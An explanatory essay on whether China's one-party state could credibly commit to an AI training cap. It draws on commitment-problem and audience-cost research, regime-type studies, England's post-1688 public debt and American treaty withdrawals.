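# Can authoritarian states make credible promises? Ruling parties, legislatures and China's word on AI restraint

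## Why a state's promise can be hard to believe

Governments sometimes promise each other that they will not build a certain weapon or use a certain technology. Political scientists have studied for decades when such promises are believable, including whether a dictatorship can bind itself as firmly as a democracy can. Advanced artificial intelligence is a new case. If China and the United States each pledged not to train AI models with more than an agreed amount of computation, who could punish Beijing for breaking its word?

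No international court or police force could punish China's government for breaking a promise to limit AI. Foreign governments could, through sanctions or export controls or by dropping their own limits, but only if they found out. Chinese voters could not remove the government, because national elections don't let them choose a different one. That leaves the senior members of the Communist Party, some of whom might have the standing to remove a leader whose broken promise had badly harmed the country. But they might approve of a secret training run that put China ahead.

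### Commitment problems and assurances

A commitment is a pledge to do something, or to refrain from it, in the future. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the other side will honour it. Game theorists use a stricter definition, in which others believe the pledge because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when it comes due, regardless of whether the promiser was sincere when signing.

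The standard account of why promises between states fail comes from a theory of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments fight when war is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, they could split what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 and avoid a war.

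Fearon found two main reasons why states might fail to reach a deal that both would like. First, each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal and no higher authority can enforce it.

Better intelligence can solve the problem of hidden information, but it does much less for the commitment problem. A rising state would gladly promise a declining rival not to exploit its future strength, because it does not want a war while it is weak. Once it is strong, though, it has little reason to keep the promise, and the declining state can see this coming. Powell (2006) is the classic demonstration that a coming shift in power can prevent a bargain from holding even when both sides know everything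 about each other's motives and capabilities. The LessWrong essay argues that this mechanism, more than hidden information, creates a serious risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to artificial superintelligence. Patell and Guest worry about the same sequence with the United States as the rising power. They examine how Washington could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and find that this would be hard. The commitment problem is therefore not unique to dictatorships, though regime type might affect how severe it is.

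A promise to cap AI is what scholars call an assurance, a promise not to do something harmful. Threats often come with assurances. A state that says "stop or I will hurt you" is also saying, as the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* puts it, "if you comply, I will not harm you". Reid Pauly, in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), argues that scholars of coercion have neglected assurances because they wrongly assume that these come automatically. The steps a government takes to make its threats convincing tend to make its assurances less convincing. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that credibility depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. People readily believe a powerful state's threats, but its promises to hold back are harder to believe because so little prevents it from changing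 its mind.

A pledge to cap AI training need not involve coercion, but it would most likely still be conditional, with China staying under the limit as long as America does. Each side would have to believe that the other's restraint would last.

Most research on how governments make it hard for themselves to break their word concerns threats. Its central idea is the audience cost, the punishment a leader suffers for going back on a public threat or promise. If a president would lose votes for threatening war and then backing down, foreigners who know this have some reason to take the threat seriously. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports a survey experiment on 1,404 people in the United States that tested whether foreigners recognise this punishment. People in a threatened country recognised that the foreign leader would be punished at home for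 backing down, and the threatening country's regime type made no difference to how severe they thought the punishment would be.

Such results can't be assumed to apply to AI restraint. When a leader backs down from a military threat, people can see that the troops haven't moved, but a broken assurance about AI may be hidden inside a data centre. Backing down also looks weak to a domestic audience, while cheating a rival may look shrewd. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

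### What has to be true for a promise to hold

A government can fail to keep a promise without deciding to break it. The leader may order a halt, but a company, a provincial government or a branch of the army may keep training AI models anyway. Outsiders may also be unable to see whether anyone has complied. The leader's willingness, the state's ability to enforce the order and outsiders' ability to check compliance can each be lacking without the others, and each problem needs a different remedy. For example, firmer resolve in Beijing would not help an American inspector who cannot count the chips in a building.

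Willingness comes down to a comparison of costs and gains. A promise holds if

G < p_d × D + p_f × F

G is how much the leader, when tempted to break the promise, thinks there is to gain by breaking it. For an AI cap, the gain might be a military or commercial lead, or just relief from the fear that the other side is cheating first.

D is the domestic punishment, which can range from a loss of standing among colleagues to removal from office and prison. p_d is the chance that a domestic audience both sees the breach and acts on it. F is the foreign punishment, which includes sanctions, the end of the other side's restraint and distrust in the state's next negotiation. p_f is the chance that foreign governments see the breach and act on it.

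Because each penalty is multiplied by its probability, a severe penalty that nobody will ever impose adds nothing to the right-hand side. Each p is the probability that someone both detects the breach and punishes it. Members of the Chinese elite might know about a forbidden training run and approve of it, in which case p_d is close to zero. American officials might be eager to retaliate but never find out about the run. D could even be negative if the people around the leader reward successful cheating.

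The inequality describes the leader's real incentives, which foreigners can only estimate. They may therefore doubt a promise that will hold, or trust one only because they have misjudged G. For this reason, Patell and Guest require the penalty to exceed the gain that even a highly aggressive government would see in reneging. Otherwise such a government can pose as a restrained one, wait until it is strong enough, and then break its word.

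Patell and Guest name two problems that powerful AI makes worse, and both fit into the inequality. The first is the power shift problem. If AI gives a country an overwhelming advantage, G becomes enormous, and F may shrink at the same time because a dominant state has less to fear from others. A penalty that looks heavy at the signing could look trivial five years later. The second is the type shift problem. Leaders change, and the same leader's aims can change once great power comes within reach, so evidence about today's intentions becomes outdated. A promise to cap AI has to survive both problems, but it is much easier to make credible if neither government is sure that AI will bring such an advantage. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty is the realistic case.

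Not every costly gesture makes a promise more credible. Money that a government spends whether or not it keeps its word (a sunk cost) appears on neither side of the inequality. It may still be evidence of the government's intentions, but an aggressive government would spend it too if doing so gained time. Public pledges work by raising D and F, as collateral does for a loan. An escrow arrangement, in which the state forfeits assets if it cheats and recovers them if it doesn't, would make a breach more expensive without relying on angry voters, though somebody would still have to detect the breach and the sum would have to be very large. The most ambitious measures, such as hardware limits on what chips can do, would make the forbidden act impossible. They would bypass the inequality altogether, but they need technology that doesn't yet work reliably.

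Verification, the methods one state uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement, mainly affects p_f. Inspectors have to establish that the AI systems they know about comply, and then that no others exist, which is harder. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a country.

### Which dictatorships have an audience

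The domestic audience that might punish a leader for breaking a promise is easy to identify in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it depends on who holds power besides the dictator. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in *Authoritarian Breakdown* (2004) that the greatest threat to a leader's survival in office usually comes from inside the ruling group, and that struggles within this group play the same role in the study of dictatorship as elections do in the study of democracy.

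Who belongs to that group varies enormously. Different kinds of authoritarian rule "differ from each other as much as they differ from democracy", according to Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, which compared 163 regimes in 94 countries and sorted them into classes:

- In a single-party regime, one party dominates access to political office and control over policy, even if other parties legally exist.
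- In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy.
- In a personalist regime, access to office and its rewards depends on the discretion of one leader.

Some regimes are mixtures. A personalist leader may also be a military officer or head a party, so the test is whether the party can make decisions that the leader cannot simply override, not just whether a party exists.

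Geddes applied the test by asking factual questions, such as whether access to high office depends on the leader's personal favour and whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus. These two matter most for promises, because officials will find it hard to unite against a leader who gave them their jobs and whose police are watching them. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) extended the classification to 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and added types such as monarchies. Its coders also recorded whether a military ruler had fellow officers killed or jailed.

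The same data show why D and p_d need separate symbols. Of the personalist dictators who lost power, 69 percent soon went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their opponents, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party-based dictatorships. A personalist ruler therefore has more to lose, but his colleagues are much less able to punish him for breaking a promise, so D is large and p_d is small. In party regimes, the party can survive the leader's fall, so his colleagues have less to fear from removing him. Later research on audience costs builds on this difference.

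Classifying regimes by type can miss changes within a regime. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* instead measures party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions that vary over time. A country can therefore score high on party dominance and still become more personalist from one decade to the next. Scholars usually class China as a single-party regime, but that label doesn't show how far Xi Jinping has moved it toward personalism.

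### Who formally chooses whom in China

China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the government, the legislature, the courts and the army. Under the party's constitution, a congress of more than two thousand delegates meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which had 205 full members when elected in 2022. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee and the general secretary, who leads the party. The Standing Committee, which had seven members in 2022, all men, holds the real decision-making power. The Central Committee also decides who sits on the party's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

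Lower-level congresses and the army elect the nearly 3,000 deputies of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Under the state constitution, the Congress elects the president and the chair of the state Central Military Commission, which is in practice the same body as the party's. It also approves the premier, and it can remove all three. Its standing committee, which is separate from the Politburo's, ratifies treaties, so a formal agreement on AI would go through it. Xi is general secretary, president and chair of the military commission.

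On paper, both an elite audience and a legislature could punish a Chinese leader. The Central Committee can expel any of its members, including the general secretary, by a two-thirds vote, and the legislature could vote him out of the presidency. In practice, the top leadership draws up the lists of names on which both bodies vote, so a leader who controls the lists has a large say in who will later judge him. The army answers to a commission whose chair, under the state constitution, has overall responsibility for its work. The answers to Geddes's two questions, about appointments and about security, may therefore differ between China's written rules and its politics.

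## The case that democracies make stronger promises

The people who can remove a democratic leader do not owe their positions to that leader. Voters decide elections, opposition parties want to replace the leader, and reporters build careers on exposing government wrongdoing. This gives democracies a high p_d in the inequality above: when a leader breaks a promise, someone at home is likely to notice and able to act. The penalty may be mild, since a defeated president returns to private life, but the leader can expect to face it.

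The best evidence that democracies make stronger promises comes from military threats and government debt, and some of it applies to AI restraint better than the rest.

### Voters and the cost of backing down

Fearon (1994) put the argument in mathematical form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modelled a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

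Suppose a leader thinks a war would do 10 units of harm. In the first week, backing down would do only 2, so the leader would rather back down than fight. By the sixth week, after the speeches and the troop movements, backing down would do 12, so the leader would rather fight. A leader who was bluffing would have wanted to get out earlier, so staying in gives the opponent some evidence that this leader is not bluffing.

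Fearon showed that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down in a crisis. Military strength that both sides can observe does not directly affect which side backs down once the crisis has begun, because both leaders already took it into account when deciding whether to enter it. He suggested that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can, and that two democracies might fear each other less as a result.

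This result is about strong audiences, and Fearon assumed rather than showed that democracies have stronger ones. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that this assumption underestimated many dictatorships. Evidence from real crises since 1945 is also thin. Leaders tend to avoid threats they cannot back out of, and voters often care more about whether a policy worked than about whether it matched the leader's words.

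If a government promised to cap AI training, voters would have no six-week confrontation to watch. To get a similar effect, the government would have to make breaking the promise politically damaging from the start, perhaps through a ratification debate in which senators from both parties put their names to the cap. Voters would then need to hear about any breach. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, tie audience costs to the press for this reason. They argue that leaders who control the media cannot show foreigners that they are bound by their promises.

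A free press also helps foreigners directly. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, compared Japan and the United States and argued that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor a state's compliance. A Chinese diplomat in Washington can read budget hearings, company filings and leaked memos, which is much more than an American diplomat can get in Beijing. Openness raises p_f, the chance that foreigners detect and punish a breach, as well as p_d. This may be democracy's most useful feature for AI restraint, because it works even if American voters feel no loyalty to a promise made to China.

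### Parliament and the Crown's debts

Debt is better evidence than crises because lenders who think a government may not repay charge it more interest or refuse to lend.

A king who has borrowed money is tempted not to repay it, but concern for his reputation restrains him for as long as he wants to borrow again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that this restraint tends to fail when it matters most. A king whose survival is at stake in a war cares little about what lenders will charge him in ten years, and one who has found other lenders has little reason to repay the old ones. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe for AI follows the same logic.

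The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the principal only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on debts of more than a million pounds.

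After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed James II, Parliament rewrote the terms on which his successors, William and Mary, could govern. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament soon gained the right to audit the Crown's spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. He also had to consider that opponents of the Crown had already dethroned Charles I and James II. North and Weingast add that the earlier opposition would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army.

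Parliament and the government then changed how the state borrowed. They set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay. When the government wanted another large loan in 1694, it invited the lenders to incorporate as the Bank of England. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a king who defaulted would have wrecked the institution he needed for future loans.

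North and Weingast cared most about who held the veto. Parliament represented the owners of wealth, so the Crown could cheat its lenders only if their own representatives agreed. Unlike an audience cost, which voters impose after a leader breaks a promise, a veto can prevent the breach. The king might still have as much to gain from defaulting in wartime, but he could no longer decide to do it alone.

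Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, and it might have cheated the lenders itself. North and Weingast think the division of powers helped to prevent this. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it, while independent courts protected property from both. The Whigs, the commercially minded party that dominated the settlement, also drew support from people a default would have hurt.

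England's government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2 to 3 percent of national output to roughly 40 percent. The country was fighting an expensive war with France, which should have made it look like a worse risk. Yet the government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Since it was borrowing far more at lower rates, lenders must have become more willing to lend. North and Weingast attribute this to the new institutions.

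Other historians of the period are less sure. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterward. Cox still defends the Revolution as a turning point, but based on a different set of constitutional reforms. Sussman and Yafeh, in a reply also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of default, stayed high and even rose in the decades after the Revolution. Rates kept jumping with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century.

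The slow fall in rates is easy to explain, since lenders may have needed forty years of regular payment before they fully trusted the new arrangement. If so, a new AI treaty is unlikely to be fully credible on the day the two presidents sign it. David Stasavage raises a harder problem. Using interest rates on English debt, he found that its credibility varied with which party controlled the two houses of Parliament, even though the constitution stayed the same. Lenders' trust therefore depended partly on the current majority.

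A foreign rival is also in a very different position from the Crown's lenders, who had friends in Parliament. China has no members in Congress, so an American promise to Beijing would need veto holders at home who wanted the cap for their own reasons, such as fear of what a more powerful model might do. Without them, Congress could agree with the president to cheat.

England was not a democracy in the 1690s. Most adults could not vote, and Parliament mainly represented people with property. If North and Weingast are right, the debt became credible because the Crown's creditors gained a veto, not because of mass elections, so a dictatorship might in principle make a similar arrangement.

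### From debt to rivalry and cooperation

Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, extended the argument from one country's finances to long rivalries between great powers. Lenders offer better terms when they have a way to punish leaders who default, and representative institutions give them one. A representative state can therefore raise more money from an economy of a given size. It can also borrow during a war and repay the debt through many years of moderate taxes, whereas a state with poor credit has to tax heavily during the war, which does more damage to its economy.

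Schultz and Weingast examined the Anglo-French rivalry of 1688 to 1815 and the Cold War, and in both the more representative side won. These two cases can show how the mechanism might work but not how much it mattered, because the rivals in each differed in many ways besides their treatment of creditors.

The evidence from more recent borrowing is mixed. Democracies' advantage in bond markets depends partly on conditions in world capital markets. Romania's communist dictatorship paid off its foreign debt in the 1980s by putting its own people through terrible hardship, while democratic Argentina and Greece have defaulted. A government that answers to its voters may find it harder to keep a promise to foreigners when keeping it hurts those voters. An AI cap could become hard to keep for the same reason if Americans came to blame it for lost jobs or a lost lead in AI, and D would then be negative.

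*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) addresses cooperation in general. It starts from the idea that domestic institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit themselves to a future course of action. Democratic leaders commit more credibly because they are accountable. They also find it harder to change course and suffer more politically at home when a policy fails, so they have more to fear from a partner who lets them down. Autocrats commit less credibly but can adjust more easily. Leeds concluded that two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy do.

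The United States and China are a mixed pair, one a democracy and the other an autocracy. If Leeds is right, an American government's ability to bind itself isn't enough to make a deal with China work. It may even make American leaders more reluctant to sign one, because they would still be bound if China cheated.

Leaders who expect to be punished for breaking promises should also make fewer of them, so some of the democracies' good record may come from caution about what they sign. That caution still helps a partner, since a promise from a cautious government is more reliable than one from a government that signs anything. But it makes the records of democracies and autocracies harder to compare, because democracies may have made promises that were easier to keep. A president who worried about being caught in a breach, for example, might insist on an AI cap so loose that American companies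 would never reach it.

### Constraints that leaders can turn on and off

By 2020 a good deal of research suggested that autocrats could face domestic constraints as tight as those on elected leaders. Hyde and Saunders (2020) reviewed this work in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* and accepted much of it, but argued that regime type still mattered. In their "malleable constraints" framework, a government's institutions set its default level of constraint, which is generally higher in democracies. Leaders can then move away from the default by exposing themselves to a domestic audience or insulating themselves from it.

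Autocrats and democratic leaders can both change how constrained they are at home. An autocrat might publicise a pledge widely so that going back on it would be embarrassing, and a democratic president might keep a programme classified so that voters never hear of it. But Hyde and Saunders argue that they can't do these things "with equal ease, frequency, or risk". An autocrat who invites the public or his colleagues to judge him on one issue may find that they go on to judge him on others. This risk helps to explain why autocrats don't seek more domestic constraint very often, even if it would make them more believable abroad.

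For a long-term promise such as an AI cap, the constraints a leader usually faces matter more than those he displays at the signing. A threat has to be believable only for the weeks of a crisis, so a constraint that a leader adopts temporarily may be enough. An AI cap has to hold for years, and Washington needs to know whether anything will restrain China's leader on the day he most wants to break it. If he was free to accept a constraint at the signing, he may be just as free to drop it by then.

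An American president could also evade a commitment by moving a forbidden training run into a secret military programme that only a few members of Congress would know about. This would be riskier than doing the same in China, because the next administration, a court or a newspaper might expose it. But AI development inside a classified facility is close to the worst case for democratic accountability, and the constraints on ordinary policy may not fully apply there.

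### The claim that law would bind only one side

Opponents of an AI agreement with China now use a version of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty with equal terms would restrict the United States more than China. They write that the rule of law in the United States and allied countries generally supports the enforcement of treaties at home, so American companies would more or less obey any limits on AI. China, they argue, lacks the rule of law and puts politics above legal restrictions, so the Communist Party could ensure that nobody there obeyed the limits.

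Much of this claim about institutions is right. A Chinese court answers to the party and could not stop the leadership from authorising a forbidden training run. The American half of the claim needs more qualification. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts often won't enforce one until Congress has passed a law to carry it out. With such a law, a company that trained an oversized model would risk prosecution, and any of its engineers could report it. Courts constrain the federal government much less. A secret military project would rarely come before a judge, and when members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw the case out in 1979. The difference in legal enforcement between the two countries is therefore large for private companies but smaller for governments.

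Dodge and Hochberg's historical parallel also weakens their case. They compare China's expected behaviour with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, but Germany was a democracy throughout the 1920s, and its elections and working courts did not make it comply with a treaty that most Germans hated. Its army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union during that decade. In December 1926 a British newspaper and a Social Democratic deputy exposed the military's dealings with the Soviets, and the government fell within weeks, which looks like an audience cost. The training continued anyway. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article about the secret aviation work.

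Dodge and Hochberg also claim that Beijing "intends to cheat", but this doesn't follow from their claim about institutions. A government that no court can restrain might still keep an agreement that served its interests. Their evidence for the intention is mostly China's conduct under trade agreements and the past behaviour of other authoritarian states.

They also say that China favours AI arms control because it is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone slowed down. That motive raises F, because Beijing could lose the American restraint it wanted if it broke its promise. China might still cheat if it thought it could do so in secret.

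Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, is nearly as pessimistic for different reasons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire (2026) argues that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up, and unlikely to abide by any it did accept. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 AI dialogue to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He adds that China distrusts arms control in general, partly because its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements.

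None of this depends on China's courts or legislature. McGuire thinks that China, with the same party in charge under the same constitution, would be far more likely to comply if the United States first tightened export controls and widened its lead, because Beijing would then fear detection and reprisal. In his view, the right-hand side of the inequality is currently too small, and Washington can make it bigger.

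Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign eagerly and cheat, and they put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". McGuire, by contrast, expects China to avoid signing anything serious for now, but thinks pressure could change this. If he is right, China's lack of independent courts makes its promises harder to secure, but not worthless. Someone who accepts Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's institutions could still agree with McGuire about what to do.

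### Elections replace the promiser

The main objection to the democratic view is that the elections that let voters punish a leader also let them install someone who never made the promise. An American president serves at most two elected terms. The successor may have campaigned against the agreement and may win votes by leaving it. Elections therefore raise what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem at regular intervals.

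Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that changing majorities and leaders make it hard for a democracy to stick to a policy over time, and that this can outweigh any audience cost. They compared how often democracies and other regimes came to the aid of allies at war, and found that democracies were less likely to intervene. This finding is awkward for the view that democracies make stronger promises, because few promises are harder to keep than a promise to join a war.

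In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied when states abandoned military alliances early between 1919 and 1989. They distinguished new leaders who drew support from the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who relied on different groups. In non-democracies, a change in the leader's supporting groups made a state more likely to break its alliances. In democracies, it made little difference.

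The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gartzke and Gleditsch measured whether a state fought for its ally, while Leeds, Mattes and Vogel measured whether it kept the treaty in force. A democracy could keep its alliances for decades and still hesitate to fight when a war came. Keeping an AI cap looks more like keeping a treaty in force, since it requires continued restraint rather than a single act of sacrifice, which makes the later study the better guide. But both studies concern promises to allies. A new president who inherits an alliance also inherits soldiers, officials and foreign governments with a stake in it, while a cap agreed with a rival would have fewer defenders.

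A change of leader can occasionally strengthen a promise. If foreign governments refuse to deal with a leader who broke a promise but will deal with a successor, voters have a practical reason to vote that leader out. A leader who expects this has more reason to comply. This incentive works only if voters value the lost cooperation, and many Americans might not miss a cap on their own AI companies.

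The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each after six months' notice and under a different president from the one who had signed it. Democracies have traditionally been more eager than autocracies to join international organisations, but Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* that several have recently wavered while authoritarian states have increased their commitments. A Chinese official who looked only at the American withdrawals would have good reason to question whether a treaty signed by one president would hold after the next election.

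The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) distinguishes open withdrawal from secret cheating in its history of failed limits on weapons. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval limits of 1922, after the other signatories had spent years building their fleets around them. Other states have stayed in a treaty and secretly built the weapons it banned, which the institute considers worse because the states that complied had no warning. Elections make open withdrawal more likely, while secret cheating is easier in a state without a free press or independent courts.

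China could protect itself against an American withdrawal more easily than the United States could protect itself against a hidden Chinese training run, because China would know about the withdrawal and could drop its own restraint in response. Six months' notice might not be enough if the withdrawing government had already bought the chips. A treaty that made the United States wait a year before leaving, with inspectors still in its data centres, would protect China from the next American election better than a pledge by the current president.

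## The case that ruling elites can hold an autocrat to a promise

Senior officials might hold a dictator to a promise, as voters do with leaders in a democracy. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks argued that a politburo or a junta can sometimes punish a leader as effectively as an electorate can. Fearon had already listed politburos among the audiences a leader might fear.

Weeks set three conditions for an audience cost. The people who could punish the leader must be able to act together, they must think backing down from a threat is worse than never making it, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is in danger. She concluded that most dictatorships meet all three. But her argument was about threats, and the people around a leader may feel differently about a broken promise to limit AI.

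### How officials decide whether to join a plot

Weeks compared the position of senior officials to a stag hunt, a standard coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after rabbits gets nothing. Each hunter therefore wants to do whatever they expect the other to do.

Removing a leader works in much the same way. Suppose an official values a successful removal at 10, keeping quiet at 3 and a failed plot at minus 20. He should join a plot only if he sees at least a 77 percent chance that enough others will join too. If the leader personally controls the secret police and could have the plotters shot, a failed plot might be worth minus 100, and the official would need to be about 94 percent sure. He would also have more trouble judging the odds, because colleagues who fear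 informers don't say what they think. Where the police answer to a committee, officials can solve much of the problem by talking to each other.

A leader who controls appointments can also make a successful plot less attractive. An official who would lose his post under a successor might value a successful removal at only 2, which is less than he gets for keeping quiet, so he would stay out even if he were certain the plot would work. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung filled top offices with relatives and loyal associates, and the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie promoted ministers from humble backgrounds who had everything to lose if he fell. The officers in Argentina's military junta, by contrast, owed their rank to the army, and they ousted three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

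Nikita Khrushchev's removal as Soviet leader in October 1964 shows how officials in a single-party regime can solve the problem. The plotters waited until they had the support of the KGB (the secret police), party officials across the country, and majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. Khrushchev had no police force of his own, which in Weeks's account kept him from discovering the plot and punishing the plotters. They also risked less than they would have under Stalin, because after his death in 1953 the party had sharply limited the KGB's power to try and sentence people.

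Khrushchev's colleagues also had little to fear if they succeeded in removing him. Party officials from across the Soviet Union elected the Central Committee, which chose the Presidium, so most senior figures did not depend on Khrushchev personally. Nearly all of them kept their positions after he fell. China's Communist Party has a similar structure on paper, but whether Xi Jinping's colleagues could still use it is a separate question.

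Khrushchev's fall is good evidence that a ruling party can remove its leader, but weaker evidence that it will punish him for breaking his word. His colleagues had many complaints, including his farm policy and constant reorganisations of the party. His most famous retreat, the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, had come two years earlier.

### Why officials would object, and how foreigners would know

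Weeks gave two reasons why officials would punish a leader for a failed bluff. Foreigners will be slower to believe that leader next time, so the country may bargain better under someone new. Even an official who was glad the leader backed down might want to replace him for this reason. A failed bluff may also suggest that the leader is incompetent. Weeks saw no reason to think that officials in a dictatorship would care less about either problem than voters do.

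She also thought that foreigners could usually tell whether a leader was in danger. They need to know only that the members of a politburo could remove the leader and have some reason to, not what each member thinks about the dispute. *The Times* of London ran stories about Khrushchev's political troubles before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In April 1963 it reported that he might be facing a crisis, and in May that he would keep his job. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, which showed foreigners that his colleagues could do little to him. New democracies and unstable dictatorships are harder to judge because nobody yet knows whether their leaders will follow the rules.

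The survey experiment in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* gives some support to this part of the argument. Respondents expected a foreign leader who made an empty threat against a United States military base to have lower approval at home than one who made no threat, by 27 percentage points in a democracy and 30 points in a dictatorship.

But the experiment asked ordinary Americans how "the people" of an unnamed dictatorship would react. Diplomats judging a politburo would have to predict the reaction of a much smaller group with different interests. Real leaders may also pay less attention to the other side's domestic politics than the theory requires. Historical research suggests that Khrushchev gave little weight to Kennedy's domestic position in 1962, even though Kennedy had announced the blockade of Cuba on television.

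### What happened when dictators made threats

To test the argument, Weeks used data on militarized disputes from 1946 to 1999, in which one state threatened or used force against another. She measured how often the target responded with a military move of its own. This resistance is a rough measure of disbelief, because a government that thinks a threat is genuine should be more hesitant to escalate than one that suspects a bluff.

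When Weeks treated all dictatorships as one group, she got the usual result that targets resist democracies less often. Once she separated the dictatorships by type, most of the democratic advantage disappeared. After adjusting for military power, distance, alliances and the subject of the dispute, she estimated that targets would resist democracies about 27 percent of the time and single-party regimes about as often. The figure was 37 percent for military regimes, 44 percent for new democracies and 48 percent for personalist regimes.

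These estimates have wide confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for military regimes includes 27 percent, so the gap between them and democracies could be due to chance. In this comparison, only personalist regimes and unsettled dictatorships clearly differed from democracies at the 95 percent level. Weeks found matching figures for democracies and single-party regimes, but this does not show that there is no difference between them.

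The pattern did not depend on China. It held when Weeks dropped China, the Soviet Union and several other states with many disputes, separately and in various combinations. But this also means that China could differ quite a bit from the average for single-party regimes.

Resistance is also an imperfect measure of whether a threat worked. A target may do nothing because it takes the threat seriously or because the incident was too minor to answer. It may also refuse the demand without responding militarily, which the data would still count as no resistance.

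Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, made a similar objection to the whole body of research. They found that the data sets scholars most often used contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind, and did not properly measure whether a threat had been effective. They therefore used a new collection of compellent threats, which demand that the target do something or face force, and found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than those from other states.

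This result weakens the claim that democracies have an advantage, but it gives little support to Weeks's explanation. Single-party leaders might be as accountable as presidents, or audience costs might add little to anyone's credibility. If the second is true, it hardly matters that single-party regimes can match democracies.

None of these data sets can include the threats that leaders decided not to make. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that a leader who would suffer badly for backing down has good reason not to bluff, so the largest penalties are the ones researchers are least likely to observe. *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* (Gibler and Hutchison, 2011) cites an earlier sample of 1,463 disputes. The state that started the dispute backed down in 38 of them, the target backed down in 85, and neither did in the other 1,340. Leaders who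 threaten and then retreat are central to the theory but rare in the data.

Gibler and Hutchison also argue that democracies can choose easier disputes. Most have settled borders and face few threats to their territory, so their leaders can take a public stand on issues where they expect support. Targets are much more likely to fight back over territory, and in those disputes democratic challengers did no better than other states and often did worse. Single-party regimes may have benefited from a similar choice. Weeks adjusted for the subject of each dispute, but no adjustment can fully account for disputes that never happened.

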